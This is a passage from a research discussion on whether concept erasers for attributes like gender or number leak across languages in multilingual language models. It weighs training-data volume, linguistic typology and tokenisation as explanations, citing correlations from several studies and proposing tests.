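| Training-data volume | Much leakage only if Cyrillic Serbian is scarce in the training data | No trend when volumes match | A scarce language leaks after every foreign eraser |
| Tokenisation | Much leakage | Leakage rises as token overlap falls | Changing only the tokens changes leakage |

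Distant languages usually have less text, so the most useful languages for testing the effect of volume are the exceptions. Galician is very close to Portuguese but has little text online, while Japanese is distant and has a lot. A Portuguese eraser for a person's gender should work better in Galician than in Japanese if structure matters most, and better in Japanese if volume does.

The evidence on training data volume is mixed. Boguraev and colleagues ranked languages by how much transfer they give and receive in mGPT, a multilingual model with public training data. This ranking correlated with the number of training documents at 0.23 for number agreement, 0.72 for pronoun gender and 0.20 for moved objects. It correlated more strongly with a language's typological closeness to the rest of the sample, at 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 respectively. This suggests that linguistic structure matters more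 than data volume, but each correlation covers only 7 to 13 languages.

Harmsen and colleagues found that data volume can change which source language looks best. English ranked first in their raw data on pretraining. After they adjusted for the number of Wikipedia articles, script, ancestry and geography, Marathi and Filipino ranked highest, although the order varied between runs. Script alone predicted little (a correlation of 0.14), while typological features predicted well even for pairs with different scripts (0.73). A five-field control that included script, family and data volume but no grammatical features reached 0.62 after tuning, compared with 0.71 for typology. They could not show that this difference was more than chance.

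Tokenisation is harder to isolate because changing the script also changes the tokens, so we would expect the same result for Serbian under either explanation. Removing accents and other marks from romanised text can separate the two, because it changes many tokens but keeps the Latin script. Verma and colleagues found that even this small change activated a largely different set of language-specific units in Hindi. It is unknown whether it also rotates the direction for number or gender, but a recovery test on both versions would show this.

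Languages can share a subspace without sharing tokens. The bilingual arithmetic networks had entirely separate vocabularies and still computed answers in nearly the same directions. Zhang and colleagues also found that performance in their models did not simply follow token overlap. But the tokenizer may treat the attribute differently in each language. If plural endings have their own token in one language but are part of longer tokens in another, the model may encode number differently even when the grammar is similar. A researcher can check this by comparing leakage for nouns whose plural ending is a separate token with leakage for other nouns in the same language.
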